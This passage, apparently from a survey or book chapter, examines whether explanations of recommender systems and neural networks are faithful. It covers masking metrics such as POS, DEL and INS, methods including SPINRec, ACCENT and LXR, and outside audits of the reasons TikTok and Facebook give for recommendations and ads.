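Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that neural networks have the same problem. If researchers may use any reversible translation, a network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task. The proof needs a few assumptions, chiefly that no layer loses information about the input and that every layer can still lead to every output. It doesn't apply to the two-neuron film network, because h₁ and h₂ don't distinguish a late user from one with short sessions. Large language models are more like the table. Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer, the usual design for these models, almost surely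 keeps all its inputs distinct when its weights are random.

They also trained such translations on real networks. In one task, Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters had to complete sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. The proposed algorithm was to check which name the sentence repeats and then output the other. With a flexible enough translation, this algorithm perfectly matched models of every size when their weights were random. It also matched, though less accurately, fully trained models that were too small to learn the task. A random network has no method for choosing names, so the translation must have supplied the method.

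The usual reply is to allow only simple translations, such as rotations. For the 410-million-parameter model, linear translations came close to a perfect match only at the end of training, after the model had learned the task, as one would expect if they were detecting something in the model. But there is good evidence that networks store some information in ways that no linear translation can recover, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. Researchers studying probes ran into the same problem and never settled it. Geiger and colleagues prefer not to assume linearity, and treat each way of dividing up a model as a hypothesis to test.

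Repeating the search on an untrained copy of the network is a sensible precaution. If the description fits the untrained copy just as well, its fit to the trained copy is not evidence of what the model learned. The film service's explanation, "the system inferred that you want something short", therefore needs more support than a translation that makes it true.

### The dispute over attention weights

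Some internal quantities seem easy to interpret directly. Many language models use attention, which gives each word a weight and then averages the words' vectors using those weights. Engineers can read the weights directly, and for years researchers used them to highlight words in a text to show why a model gave its answer.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain the predictions of recurrent neural networks that classified texts and answered questions. The weights generally correlated only weakly with other measures of importance, including how much the output changed when a word was removed. They also often found very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. They argued that if a model would have given the same answer while attending to other words, its attention weights don't explain the answer.

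Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that an explanation can be good without being the only one, and that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each text, so there was no reason to think that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to make similar predictions with different attention. A simpler model that saw each word without its context did better when given attention weights from the ordinary models than from the altered ones, which suggests that ordinary training puts useful information in the weights. On some datasets, though, models that weighted every word equally did about as well as models with learned attention, so attention could hardly explain the predictions there.

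The search for alternative weights shows that particular weights weren't necessary, but it doesn't show that the model didn't use them. If two words have nearly the same vector, moving attention from one to the other barely changes the weighted average of the vectors. Wiegreffe and Pinter's results don't show that the highlights are faithful either, and they don't claim this. By the time a recurrent network applies attention, each word's vector already contains information from its neighbours, so a large weight at a word's position doesn't establish that the model chose its answer because of that word. Testing that still requires changing the word and running the model again.

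### Models built with readable concepts

Another approach is to give a model labelled states during training, so that nobody has to search for them afterwards. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, a language model trained this way. Its developers built a library of more than 33,000 concepts, such as topics and tones of voice, and used an automatic labeller to mark where they appear in the training text. The model learns to detect the concepts and has a vector for each one. Its score for a possible output word y is a sum of three parts:

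$$\ell_y = \text{labelled concepts} + \text{unlabelled concepts} + \text{residual}$$

The paper's two conditions for faithfulness, agreement and validity, apply to changes in these concepts as well as to changes in the input. For a predicted change in the score of $\hat{\Delta}\ell_y$ and an observed change of $\Delta\ell_y$, agreement means that

$$|\Delta\ell_y - \hat{\Delta}\ell_y| \le \xi$$

where ξ is the permitted error. In the film recommender, z contributes 3 points to film A's margin, so setting it to 0 should reduce the margin by 3. It does, from 1.5 to −1.5. Validity limits such edits to values like those the model met in training, which allows z = 0 but not z = 5. For changes to the input, Steerling-8B replaces words with a "mask" token. Training covered up words with this same token, so the model has learned to treat it as missing information.

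The sum is exact because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave out, so the parts would add up even if the concepts were meaningless. The developers therefore train the model to keep the residual small, and measure how much of each prediction comes from concepts. But that measure includes unlabelled concepts, which far outnumber the labelled ones, so a high result could come mostly from states that nobody has named. The sum also starts from the concepts, so it doesn't show how the earlier layers determined which of them were present.

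Human ratings are decent evidence that the library's concept names suit the text behind the concepts. Annotators saw words typical of that text and rated possible names for each concept from 1 to 5. The library's names averaged 3.98, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 for names of similar but different concepts. These ratings don't test whether the model's internal state means the same thing as the name. The developers check that separately by asking a language model whether the words a concept promotes match its name.

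The drawbacks of these features seem fairly small. The concept module makes up 4% of the model's parameters, and Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. A company that wants to tell users what its system inferred would be much better off with such a model than with an ordinary network and a probe.

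### Latent tokens in a working recommender

The short-video company Kuaishou uses a recommender whose internal states are less closely connected to words. In *OneLatent*, Jiang, Du and colleagues (2026) started with a language model that could write out its reasoning before recommending an item, but writing it out was slow. They added three special tokens between the user's information and the recommendation. During training, the model first learned to write a larger model's reasoning after these tokens, then to go straight from the tokens to an item. The finished system handles about 17 times as many requests per second as the version that writes out its reasoning, because it goes straight to the recommendation.

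To find out whether the recommendations depend on the tokens, Jiang and colleagues edited them in the finished model without retraining it. They measured how often the code of the item the user actually chose next was among the model's top 64 suggestions:

| Tokens before the recommendation | Share of correct codes in the top 64 |
|---|---|
| All three, in the learned order | 0.1993 |
| One removed | 0.1936 to 0.1960 |
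| Same three, reordered | 0.1953 to 0.1957 |
| Replaced with random ordinary tokens | 0.1942 to 0.1950 |

Every edit made the recommendations worse, so both the choice of tokens and their order affect the model's output. But accuracy fell by at most 0.57 percentage points, and the model kept about 97% of it even when random tokens replaced all three. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning need not be stored only at these positions, because the model can still read the user's full history.

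Even the small loss is hard to interpret. In the model's final training, each example had either the three special tokens in their usual order or no special tokens at all. None had only some of the tokens, or shuffled or random ones, so the edits don't meet the validity condition, and some of the loss may come from unfamiliar input. Running the same model with no special tokens would have been a fairer comparison.

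The edits also can't show what the system inferred about a particular person, because every user gets the same three tokens. To look for this information, Jiang and colleagues had the model write out reasoning from a user's profile and the tokens, without the viewing history. Its average similarity to the larger model's reasoning for the same user was about 0.8, where 1 means identical in meaning. They don't report the similarity for mismatched users, so it's unclear how much lower it would be if the two texts were about different people. They also warn that the figure doesn't measure step-by-step faithfulness, since the profile was still in the model's input.

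A better test would copy the internal signals at the three positions from one user's run into another's. If the recommendations then moved towards the first user's interests, that would be some evidence that those signals carry what the system inferred about that user.

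## Testing explanations of recommendations by editing the user's history

Services rarely tell users about a recommender's internal signals. They usually name something from the user's history, as in "because you watched X and Y", and anyone who can run the recommender can test an explanation of this kind:

1. Represent the user as a list with a 1 for every item they have watched, bought or liked, and a 0 for every other item.
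2. Change the 1s to 0s for the items that the explanation names. Researchers call this masking.
3. Run the recommender on the edited list and rank the items again.
4. See how far the recommended item has fallen.

Masking doesn't change the recommender's weights, so it takes much less computation than the retraining that Tran, Ghazimatin and Saha Roy used. But the model keeps whatever it learned from the masked viewings, so the test only shows what the existing model would recommend to someone with a slightly different history.

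### Four metrics, worked on user 1

Barkan, Schein and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration*, use four metrics. ("Fidelity" is their word for faithfulness.) Let $f_y(x)$ be the score of the recommended item y for a user with history x. Write $x^{\setminus K_e}$ for the history without the explanation's top $K_e$ items, and $x^{K_e}$ for a history that contains only those items. Then

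$$\text{POS@}K_r = \mathbb{1}\bigl[\text{rank}_y(x^{\setminus K_e}) \le K_r\bigr], \qquad \text{CDCG} = \frac{1}{\log_2\bigl(1+\text{rank}_y(x^{\setminus K_e})\bigr)}$$

$$\text{DEL} = \frac{f_y(x^{\setminus K_e})}{f_y(x)}, \qquad \text{INS} = \frac{f_y(x^{K_e})}{f_y(x)}$$

POS is 1 if the recommended item is still in the top $K_r$ after masking, and 0 otherwise. CDCG is 1 if the item is still ranked first, and decreases as its rank drops. DEL is the share of the item's score that remains after masking, and INS is the share that remains when only the named items are kept, so these two are comprehensiveness and sufficiency written as ratios. Higher is better for INS, and lower is better for the other three.

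The film recommender's inputs can stand in for history items. User 1 has D = 1 and L = 1, and film A beats film B by 3 to 1.5:

| Reason given for film A | Scores after masking it | POS@1 | DEL | CDCG | INS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late evening (L) | A 1, B 2.5 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Documentary habit (D) | A 2, B −1 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 |

The late-evening explanation scores better on every metric. The documentary habit still gets some credit under DEL, because masking it lowers film A's score by a third. It gets none under POS or CDCG, because film A stays first. DEL and INS don't take the rival film into account, so they can't be used to test a claim about why one film ranks above another.

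### LISTEN, an early test on a news service

ter Hoeve, Odijk and colleagues (2018), in *Faithfully Explaining Rankings in a News Recommender System*, had already built an explanation method around this difference between scores and ranks. Their illustration is a recommender that scores articles by 0.2x₀ + 0.3x₁ + 0.5x₂, where x₂ is never below 0.6. The top article scores 1, and x₂ contributes half of that. Yet lowering x₂ as far as it can go leaves the article first with 0.8, while lowering x₁ to 0 cuts its score to 0.7 and drops it to second place. The article's rank therefore depends on x₁, although x₂ contributes more to its score.

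LISTEN changes each feature of each article in turn, reranks the whole list and measures how much the order has changed, giving most weight to the top of the list. It treats the features that change the order most as the reasons for the ranking. LISTEN shows users only the reasons that moved an article up the list, because a line such as "you see this because you don't like politics" would confuse them even if it were true.

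LISTEN took about 30 seconds to explain one article, so ter Hoeve and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate it. The network matched LISTEN's output with 98.7% accuracy and took about a millisecond. They then ran a 14-day trial at Blendle, a news service. Half the users saw the network's reasons, and half saw the service's existing rule-based ones, such as "Because you often read about" a given topic. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they read.

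The trial reassured Blendle, which didn't want to lose readers by adding explanations, but it didn't test faithfulness. The evidence on faithfulness comes from the three-article example, where LISTEN found the right feature for the first and last articles but sometimes confused two features with similar effects on the middle one. LISTEN also changes only one feature at a time. ter Hoeve and colleagues justify this by pointing out that Blendle's features are independent, but independent features can still substitute for each other in the score. LISTEN would rate each of User 2's two features, the late hour and the short sessions, as unimportant even if the time of day were unrelated to how long people watch.

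### Fixing the length of the explanation

To compare explanation methods, researchers borrowed deletion and insertion curves from image classification, changing part of the user's history, such as a tenth, at each step. Baklanov, Bogina and colleagues (2025) identify three faults in this approach in *Refining Fidelity Metrics for Explainable Recommendations*.

A fixed percentage of the history is a different number of items for different users. *From Top-1 to Top-K* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) studies explanation methods using MovieLens film ratings, where the average user has about 95 films, so a tenth is nine or ten films. In its Amazon fashion data, the average user has 5.5 purchases, so a tenth is about half a purchase.

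Averaging over the whole history also rewards a method for placing the sixtieth film correctly, although the user will see only the first two or three. And the procedure mixes items that support the recommendation with items that oppose it. If we mask both of user 1's inputs, film A's score falls to 0 and DEL reaches its best value. But film B's score falls to 0 too, so the films tie, whereas masking late evening alone put film B clearly ahead. Including the documentary habit in the explanation improved its DEL value but weakened its effect on the ranking.

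Baklanov and colleagues therefore test explanations of a fixed length and leave out the opposing items. The choice of length greatly changes the results. Barkan and colleagues report both versions. For one recommender on MovieLens, their best method has a POS@5 of 0.41 when they average over the whole history and 0.975 when they mask only the two highest-ranked films in the explanation. This means that masking those two films pushed the recommended film out of the top five for only 2.5% of users. Masking four did so for 9%.

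The figures were better on Yahoo! Music data, where removing two items was enough for 28% of users and removing four was enough for 54%. But on MovieLens, "because you watched X and Y" would almost never be true if it meant that the film would have left the top five without X and Y in the user's history. The explanation method may not be the cause, because if a recommendation depends a little on each of fifty films, no pair of them is necessary.

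INS can rise well above 1 when only a few inputs are kept. For another recommender on MovieLens, keeping only the top two films gave the recommended film 3.6 times its original score. This can happen when the removed inputs had been lowering the score. In the film example, user 1's score for film B rises from 1.5 to 2.5, an INS of 1.67, when only the documentary habit is kept, because the late hour had lowered it. In a real recommender, a very high INS could also mean that the model behaves oddly when someone has watched just two films.

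### How SPINRec builds an explanation

Barkan and colleagues' own method is called SPINRec. It adapts path integration, the idea behind Integrated Gradients, to recommenders. The method starts from a baseline history z and moves gradually to the user's actual history x, along the path $r(t) = tx + (1-t)z$ as t goes from 0 to 1. On the way, it adds up how steeply the score responds to each item:

$$m_i = (x_i - z_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_y(r(t))}{\partial r_i}\,dt$$

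The attributions $m_i$ add up to the difference between the user's score and the baseline's.

The usual baseline is an empty history. With that choice, a film that the user hasn't watched has $x_i - z_i = 0$ and so can't receive any credit or blame. Barkan and colleagues object that modern recommenders also use what people haven't watched. SPINRec therefore uses the histories of other users, chosen at random, as baselines. Here are the attributions for film A's score and user 1 with two different baselines:

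| Baseline | D | L | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty history (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Midday documentary watcher with short sessions (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Both rows are correct. The second baseline user also gets a score of 3 for film A, so the attributions relative to that user add up to 0. The documentary habit gets 0 because both users have it. Short sessions get −1 even though user 1 doesn't have them, because moving from the baseline to user 1 removes something that switches z on, and the late hour replaces it.

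Each sampled baseline can give a different explanation, so SPINRec computes one explanation per baseline, scores them all with a faithfulness metric such as those above, and keeps the best-scoring one. Sampling more than about ten baselines adds little.

### What SPINRec's results show

Barkan and colleagues tested SPINRec on three recommenders. The first, matrix factorization, gives each user and item a short list of numbers and scores an item by multiplying the two lists. The second, a variational autoencoder, compresses the user's history and reconstructs it with likely additions. The third, neural collaborative filtering, combines matrix factorization with a neural network. They used data from MovieLens, Yahoo! Music and Pinterest, but report the Pinterest results only in the project's code repository.

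These are some of the results for matrix factorization on MovieLens, averaged over the removal steps:

| Method | POS@5 (lower is better) | DEL (lower) | INS (higher) | CDCG (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, with history items in groups | 0.812 | 0.851 | 0.858 | 0.734 |
| ACCENT | 0.707 | 0.729 | 0.910 | 0.652 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.646 | 0.776 | 0.911 | 0.589 |
| LIME | 0.644 | 0.735 | 0.928 | 0.576 |
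| LXR | 0.457 | 0.593 | 0.936 | 0.442 |
| FIA | 0.432 | 0.570 | 0.938 | 0.422 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.431 | 0.564 | 0.938 | 0.422 |
| Path integration, one baseline | 0.418 | 0.555 | 0.939 | 0.411 |
| SPINRec | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.939 | 0.405 |

Cosine similarity, the simplest method in the table, lists the items in the user's history that most resemble the recommended one. It doesn't test how removing an item changes the recommendation, yet it beats SHAP in every column for all three recommenders on both MovieLens and Yahoo! Music.

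This version of SHAP did badly, but the result doesn't count against Shapley values in general. Exact values are impractical to compute for a history of a hundred films, so this version first groups the films into ten clusters, which makes it hard to tell which film in a cluster mattered. DeepSHAP, a faster approximation that works backwards through the model, ranks near the top of the same table, so we learn little about the quality of a service's explanations from knowing only that it uses "SHAP".

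SPINRec's better scores are harder to interpret because it chooses its explanation with the same kind of metric that the researchers then use to judge the explanation. It generates about ten candidates and keeps the one that scores best, while most of the other methods produce only one.

Comparing the full method with the plain version, which uses one baseline, shows how much this could matter. On MovieLens, the full method improves POS@5 from 0.418 to 0.410 for matrix factorization, from 0.236 to 0.189 for the autoencoder and from 0.211 to 0.185 for neural collaborative filtering. Barkan and colleagues credit the larger gains to the sampled baselines, which let unwatched items contribute. But the plain version produces only one explanation, so the comparison can't separate the effect of better baselines from that of having more explanations to choose from. The results level off at around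 ten baselines, as they also would if SPINRec were just picking the best of a growing number of explanations. A more informative test would give every method ten candidates, or choose explanations with INS and judge them with POS.

If masking the films SPINRec names pushes the recommendation down, the recommendation still depended on those films, however the method found them. SPINRec's win on the masking test is good evidence of that dependence, but much weaker evidence that the individual numbers are right. It doesn't support the credit given to unwatched films, because masking only changes watched films to unwatched (1s to 0s) and never tests what would happen if the user had watched something else.

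### Searching for a set that changes the recommendation

If high scores on POS were the only aim, it would be simpler to search for a counterfactual explanation, here the smallest set of items whose removal changes the recommendation. Hasami and Mansoury (2025), in *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models*, describe the search in ACCENT, the method that Tran, Ghazimatin and Saha Roy developed. For a recommended item r, a rival r* and a history H, ACCENT looks for

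$$\min_{E \subseteq H} |E| \quad \text{such that} \quad f_r(H \setminus E) < f_{r^*}(H \setminus E)$$

It estimates the scores after each removal instead of retraining the recommender. It finds {L} for user 1 and {L, S} for user 2, the redundant pair that one-at-a-time tests miss. *Counterfactual Explainable Recommendation* (2021) applies the same idea to the item instead of the user, looking for the smallest change to an item's qualities that would stop the system from recommending it.

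Several different sets of history items may work equally well as an explanation, and sometimes the search finds none. Hasami and Mansoury ran ACCENT for 500 users on each of two datasets and got no explanation for 14.6% of the MovieLens users and 27.1% of the Amazon video game users. ACCENT also tends to choose popular items, which can puzzle people with unusual tastes. To counter this, Hasami and Mansoury had a language model summarise each user's tastes and removed the items that fitted the summary worst before the search. The explanations moved closer to what users normally watch, but failures on MovieLens rose to 21.2%. An out-of-character film may well be the real reason for a recommendation, so the filter makes explanations more plausible but rules out some faithful ones in advance.

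Varasteh and colleagues explain why one item ranks above another by finding items whose removal from the user's history reverses the order. Their best version did this for 80% of MovieLens users when the recommender used matrix factorization, but it removed 24 films on average. A list of 24 films isn't much of an explanation, and they suggest summarising such lists, for example as "25 Marvel action films". The average also makes the method look better than it is, because it excludes users for whom the method failed.

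They also tested SHAP with ten clusters, and it reversed the pair for only 32% of those users. Removing the user's films in order of popularity worked for 56%, and this crude rule beat SHAP in all six combinations of dataset and recommender. Their own method also seems to rely heavily on popular items. When they excluded the most popular 15% of items from the explanations, the share of Yahoo users whose pair it could reverse fell from 87% to 24% with matrix factorization.

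The share of cases that a method can explain is worth reporting, but *Learning Post-Hoc Causal Explanations for Recommendation* (2020) calls it "model fidelity", so a reader might think it measures whether the explanations are true.

### What replicated

Nguyen and colleagues reimplemented eleven counterfactual methods and ran them under one procedure, on three datasets and six recommenders, with 500 users per dataset. For methods that rank the user's history, they removed a tenth of it at a time and recorded how long the recommended item survived. They did this once starting with the items that the method called most important and once starting with the least important. A good method should give a low figure the first time and a high figure the second. The table shows the average share of steps at which the item was still in the top three, for matrix factorization:

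| Method | MovieLens, most important first | MovieLens, least important first | Amazon, most important first | Amazon, least important first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXR | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| LIME | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| SHAP | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| ACCENT | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

LXR is a neural network that learns which items in a user's history to name as the explanation for a recommendation. *A Counterfactual Framework for Learning and Evaluating Explanations for Recommender Systems* (2024) introduced it, along with several of the metrics researchers now use to judge such methods. Its reported lead held up in a replication, where it had the best score on all three datasets when important items were removed first. However, the replication's eleven methods didn't include DeepSHAP, FIA or path integration, the strongest rivals in Barkan and colleagues' table.

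On the Amazon dataset, LIME's and ACCENT's rankings of a user's purchases carried almost no information about which purchases mattered. Removing important items first gave low, seemingly good figures for every method, but for these two, removing items in the reverse order gave practically the same figures. The recommendations probably collapsed whichever purchases the researchers removed, because most users had only a handful.

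LXR did not perform best on every recommender. On DiffRec, which builds recommendations by gradually removing noise from a user's data, LIME did best by a wide margin. So a company can't assume that an explanation method chosen from a published ranking will work on its own system.

The results were also less clear when methods had to name a definite set of items. On MovieLens with matrix factorization, removing the films LXR chose pushed the target film out of the top three 81% of the time, compared with 18% for ACCENT. But LXR removed 11 films on average, while ACCENT removed one. These figures don't show which method chose better films, because the sets did not have the fixed length that Baklanov and colleagues recommend.

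Some recommenders pass information through a network of users and items, so other people's interactions can affect a user's recommendations and may appear in the explanation. GREASE, a method designed for these recommenders, displaced the target item 85% of the time on the small Amazon dataset but only 19% of the time on MovieLens. C2Explainer displaced it 98% of the time on MovieLens, but changed about 222,000 interactions to do so, in a dataset of about 575,000. So many changes do little to explain a recommendation. Three of the methods ran out of memory on at least one of the larger datasets.

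### Explaining a whole list

Most of these tests concern one recommended item, but users see a list. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also looked for a single set of changes that would displace all of the top K items at once. If $i_1, \dots, i_K$ are the original recommendations and $x^p$ is the edited history, they measure the share that drop out:

$$\text{PN-S@}K = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}\bigl[\text{rank}_{i_k}(x^p) > K\bigr]$$

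A second metric, PN-R, gives more weight to changes near the top:

$$\text{PN-R@}K = 1 - \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}\bigl[\text{rank}_{i_k}(x^p)\le K\bigr]\,/\,\log_2\bigl(\text{rank}_{i_k}(x^p)+1\bigr)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}1/\log_2(k+1)}$$

The best explanation of a list can differ from the best explanation of its first item. Suppose the film service shows user 1 the top two films, and film C (0.5D + 0.5z) is again a candidate. Film C scores 1, less than film B's 1.5, so the list is A, then B.

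| Input masked | New scores (A, B, C) | New list | PN-S@2 | PN-R@2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late evening | 1, 2.5, 0.5 | B, A | 0 | 0 |
| Documentary habit | 2, −1, 0.5 | A, C | 0.5 | 0.39 |

Late evening puts film A first but doesn't affect which two films appear. Film B appears because of the documentary habit. Both list metrics give late evening a zero, even though masking it reverses the order. PN-R accounts for position, but the sum in its numerator stays the same when the same films trade places. A service that wants to explain the order of its list needs a different test, such as LISTEN's comparison of whole rankings.

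The methods that did well on single items mostly did well on lists too. The main exception was CLEAR, a method for network-based recommenders, which came second on single items in the Amazon data but near the bottom on lists. Nguyen and colleagues couldn't establish whether this was a general weakness, because CLEAR ran out of memory on the other two datasets. Items lower in the list were generally easier to displace when the methods ranked the user's history, so a test of only the top recommendation uses the hardest case.

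## Written reasons for recommendations, on platforms and from language models

Masking tests require running the recommender on an edited history. TikTok and Facebook users can't do this, and neither can most researchers, so they have to judge a platform's written reasons from outside the system.

### TikTok's reasons and what the accounts had done

According to Dazed, TikTok began adding a question-mark icon to its "For You" feed in December 2022 to tell users why it recommended a video. Pixel Envy's *TikTok to Begin Showing Users Why a Video Was Recommended to Them* welcomed the tool but found its explanations about as limited as those given for online ads.

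In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) used automated accounts (sockpuppets) to check the reasons TikTok gives for recommending videos. They compared the reasons for a large set of recommended videos with the videos' metadata and with what each account had done. TikTok gave one account the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of its recommended videos, although that account had never commented on anything. TikTok also always included some generic reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country", which may be true but aren't about the user.

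Nobody needs access to the ranker to see that the comment explanation is false, because an account with no comments can't have earned a recommendation by commenting. (TikTok's records might have wrongly contained comments, in which case the reason would be faithful to the ranker but false about the user.)

However, the same check passes any reason whose premise is true. User 1 usually finishes documentaries, so an auditor who compared "because you watch documentaries" with the account's behaviour would find nothing wrong, even though the habit reduced film A's lead. The 34% is good evidence that one account was given false reasons, but it doesn't show how many of the other reasons were faithful.

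### Facebook's ad explanations

Outside researchers have an advantage with ads, because they can buy one and know exactly whom they aimed it at. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, used this to audit Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" button. They describe three processes that bring an ad to a user:

1. Facebook infers attributes of its users, such as "new mover", from their activity and from outside data.
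2. An advertiser selects the attributes of the people it wants to reach.
3. Facebook runs an auction between competing ads and matches the winners to users.

The researchers collected 26,173 ads and their explanations from 35 people who had installed a browser extension. They also ran their own campaigns aimed at those people, to compare Facebook's explanations with the attributes they had selected. The explanations named at most one attribute, however many the researchers had used. Facebook appeared to choose the most common one, so an advertiser could hide a sensitive attribute by adding a very common one. Some explanations suggested the advertiser "may" have selected attributes the researchers had never specified.

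Few audits of a real platform have ground truth this good, but it covers only the advertiser's choices. An explanation could list everything the advertiser asked for and still omit why Facebook showed the ad to this person instead of someone else in the audience. Andreou and colleagues left the matching process for future work.

That omission matters more now that advertisers can let a machine-learning system choose the audience. Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, studied Facebook after its parent company, Meta, introduced one such system, Advantage+. They collected 3,868 ads from 201 users and picked out the local ones, such as ads for events in a particular town. For 67% of the local ads, the explanation contained only generic information, such as that the user was over 18 and lived in the United States. The explanations for another 17% mentioned an interest,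 and those for 16% mentioned the user's activity.

The generic explanations that Castleman and Korolova call unfaithful may accurately report what the advertiser selected. A plumber in Denver, for example, might set the location only to the United States and let Meta's system find the customers. The explanation "lives in the United States" would then match the plumber's setting but leave out whatever led the system to people in Denver. The researchers couldn't confirm that Advantage+ was responsible, because Facebook doesn't disclose which ads use it.

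In 2023, Meta added a "Your activity" section to its ad explanations, which lists past actions as influences on the choice of ad. According to Castleman and Korolova, the list comes from models similar to the ones that deliver the ads. Two models can make the same predictions for different reasons, so the list may not reflect why the delivery models chose the ad.

### What outsiders can establish about a hidden ranker

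Auditors can also experiment on accounts. Suppose an auditor opens two accounts on the film service, gives both a history of usually finishing documentaries, and then uses one late in the evening and the other at midday. The service lists film A first on the late account and film B first on the midday account. The auditor can conclude that the late hour, or something that goes with it, such as the phone's night mode, changed the ranking.

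The auditor then opens a third account, which watches late but never finishes documentaries. Film A comes first again, so the documentary habit wasn't necessary for that ranking. But the auditor can't tell that the habit was lowering film A's score, because a feed shows only the order of the films. The auditor also couldn't confirm, with any number of accounts, that the system inferred a wish for something short, because the film recommender and the table of scores produce identical feeds.

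Real platforms are much harder to test. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, repeated earlier sockpuppet studies of what changes a TikTok feed. They ran accounts in pairs, with one as a control, and used pairs that behaved identically to measure how much two feeds differ by chance. The work took about nine person-months. They found that watching a video affected the feed most, whereas an earlier study had found that following a creator did.

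Some of that change may come from how TikTok handles bots. The account data that Mosnar and colleagues requested under European privacy law suggested that the recommender had ignored the bots' likes and follows in some tests. So if TikTok's explanations never mention a sockpuppet's likes, the explanations may be incomplete, or the recommender may have ignored the likes. The researchers also found that choosing a different metric could completely change their findings.

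Experiments like these are still the best way to find out which actions change a feed. In *When 'For You' Isn't for You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), marking videos as "Not Interested" was the most effective explicit way to remove a topic, but on many accounts the topic filled the feed again once the marking stopped. Castleman and Korolova ran a similar experiment with Facebook's "See less" button for ad topics and found no significant effect. They call the button ineffective, which is a bit strong given that each person contributed at most 22 ads. The share of parenting ads fell from 16.3% to 13.9% among people who pressed the button and rose from 13.0% to 19.1% among the rest (p = 0.23).

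Creators who suspect that TikTok is hiding their posts make their own comparisons. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) aims to show where the same logic fails in formal audits.

An outsider can sometimes prove that an explanation leaves something out. *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2014) looked at Google's Ad Settings page, which displays the interests Google has inferred about a user. The paper calls such a page opaque if some browsing activity significantly changes the ads but not the page. It doesn't test for full transparency, because the ads might reflect a different interest that correlates with the one shown. To confirm that a stated reason is the real one, someone with access to the ranker has to change that input and rerun the ranker.

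### Why text trained on reviews drifts from the ranker

Companies do have that access, but many systems for writing explanations aren't designed to report what the ranker did. A common approach in research is to train one system both to predict a user's rating of an item and to write the review that the user would write. The system then presents the review as its explanation. For user u and item i, with a real rating of r and a prediction of $\hat r$, a simple version of the training objective is to minimise

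$$(\hat r - r)^2 - \log p(\text{review} \mid u, i)$$

The squared error rewards accurate ratings, and the other term rewards text that resembles the user's real review. Neither term rewards the text for naming the factors that affected the predicted rating. If people who liked film A mostly praised its photography, the system would learn to write about photography, even if the rating it predicted depended only on D and z.

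Xie, McAuley and Majumder (2022), in *On Faithfulness and Coherence of Language Explanations for Recommendation Systems*, tested four systems that write reviews as explanations. For their main test of faithfulness, they took real four- and five-star reviews and had another language model rewrite each one as negative. They then checked which version each system considered more likely. The figures are the share of cases in which the system preferred the positive original, where chance is 50%:

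| System | Amazon films | TripAdvisor | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Att2Seq | 14.6% | 43.5% | 47.9% |
| NRT | 55.8% | 43.0% | 55.8% |
| PETER | 60.3% | 47.3% | 49.4% |
| PEPLER | 70.0% | 63.3% | 21.0% |

Most of these results are close to chance, and two are far below it. PEPLER, which is built on GPT-2, did best on two datasets, but its rating predictions were the least accurate on all three. Xie and colleagues see this as a warning that a powerful language model can make a system seem more explainable than it is.

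The test is fairly indirect. It compares two versions of a customer's review instead of examining the system's own explanation, and it never changes the predicted rating. A system might also favor the negative version just because the rewriting made it read more smoothly.

In another test, a separate model estimated the rating from the generated text, and Xie and colleagues concluded that the text generally matched the system's prediction. But their results table lists exactly the same error for NRT, PETER and PEPLER on every dataset. Three systems that write different text are unlikely to have identical errors, so I would not rely on those figures. The study gives good reason to doubt these explanations, but it doesn't prove that any particular one is false.

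### Agreement with reviews is not agreement with the ranker

Researchers usually score generated explanations by comparing them with real reviews. BERTScore, a popular measure, uses a language model to compare the meanings of the words in two texts. Sani, Meskin and colleagues (2025), in *FIRE*, show that a garbled sentence can score highly. They compared a guest's praise for a hotel's spacious rooms and beautiful city view with "The beautiful rooms and spacious city view love I" and got a BERTScore of 0.94.

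Kabongo and Guigue (2026), in *Sur la Cohérence Factuelle des Modèles de Recommendation Explicables*, used a language model to extract short factual statements from Amazon reviews in five product categories, then tested whether the explanations from six systems agreed with them. The explanations closely resembled the reviews, with BERTScores of 0.81 to 0.90, but their precision, the share of their statements that a language model judged the reviews to support, was only 4.38% to 32.88%.

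These figures measure agreement with reviews and don't involve the ranker. If a reviewer had praised film A's photography, "beautifully photographed" would count as correct, even though it has no effect on the film's score. If no reviewer had mentioned the film's length, "short enough for a late evening" would count as an error, even though it is close to the real reason user 1 saw film A first. A system could therefore reach 100% precision without giving any faithful explanations.

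### Language models that never see the ranker's computation

In many newer systems, a general-purpose language model separate from the recommender writes the reason for a recommendation. It may receive the user's tastes and a one-sentence description of the ranking method, but not the computation that produced the ranking.

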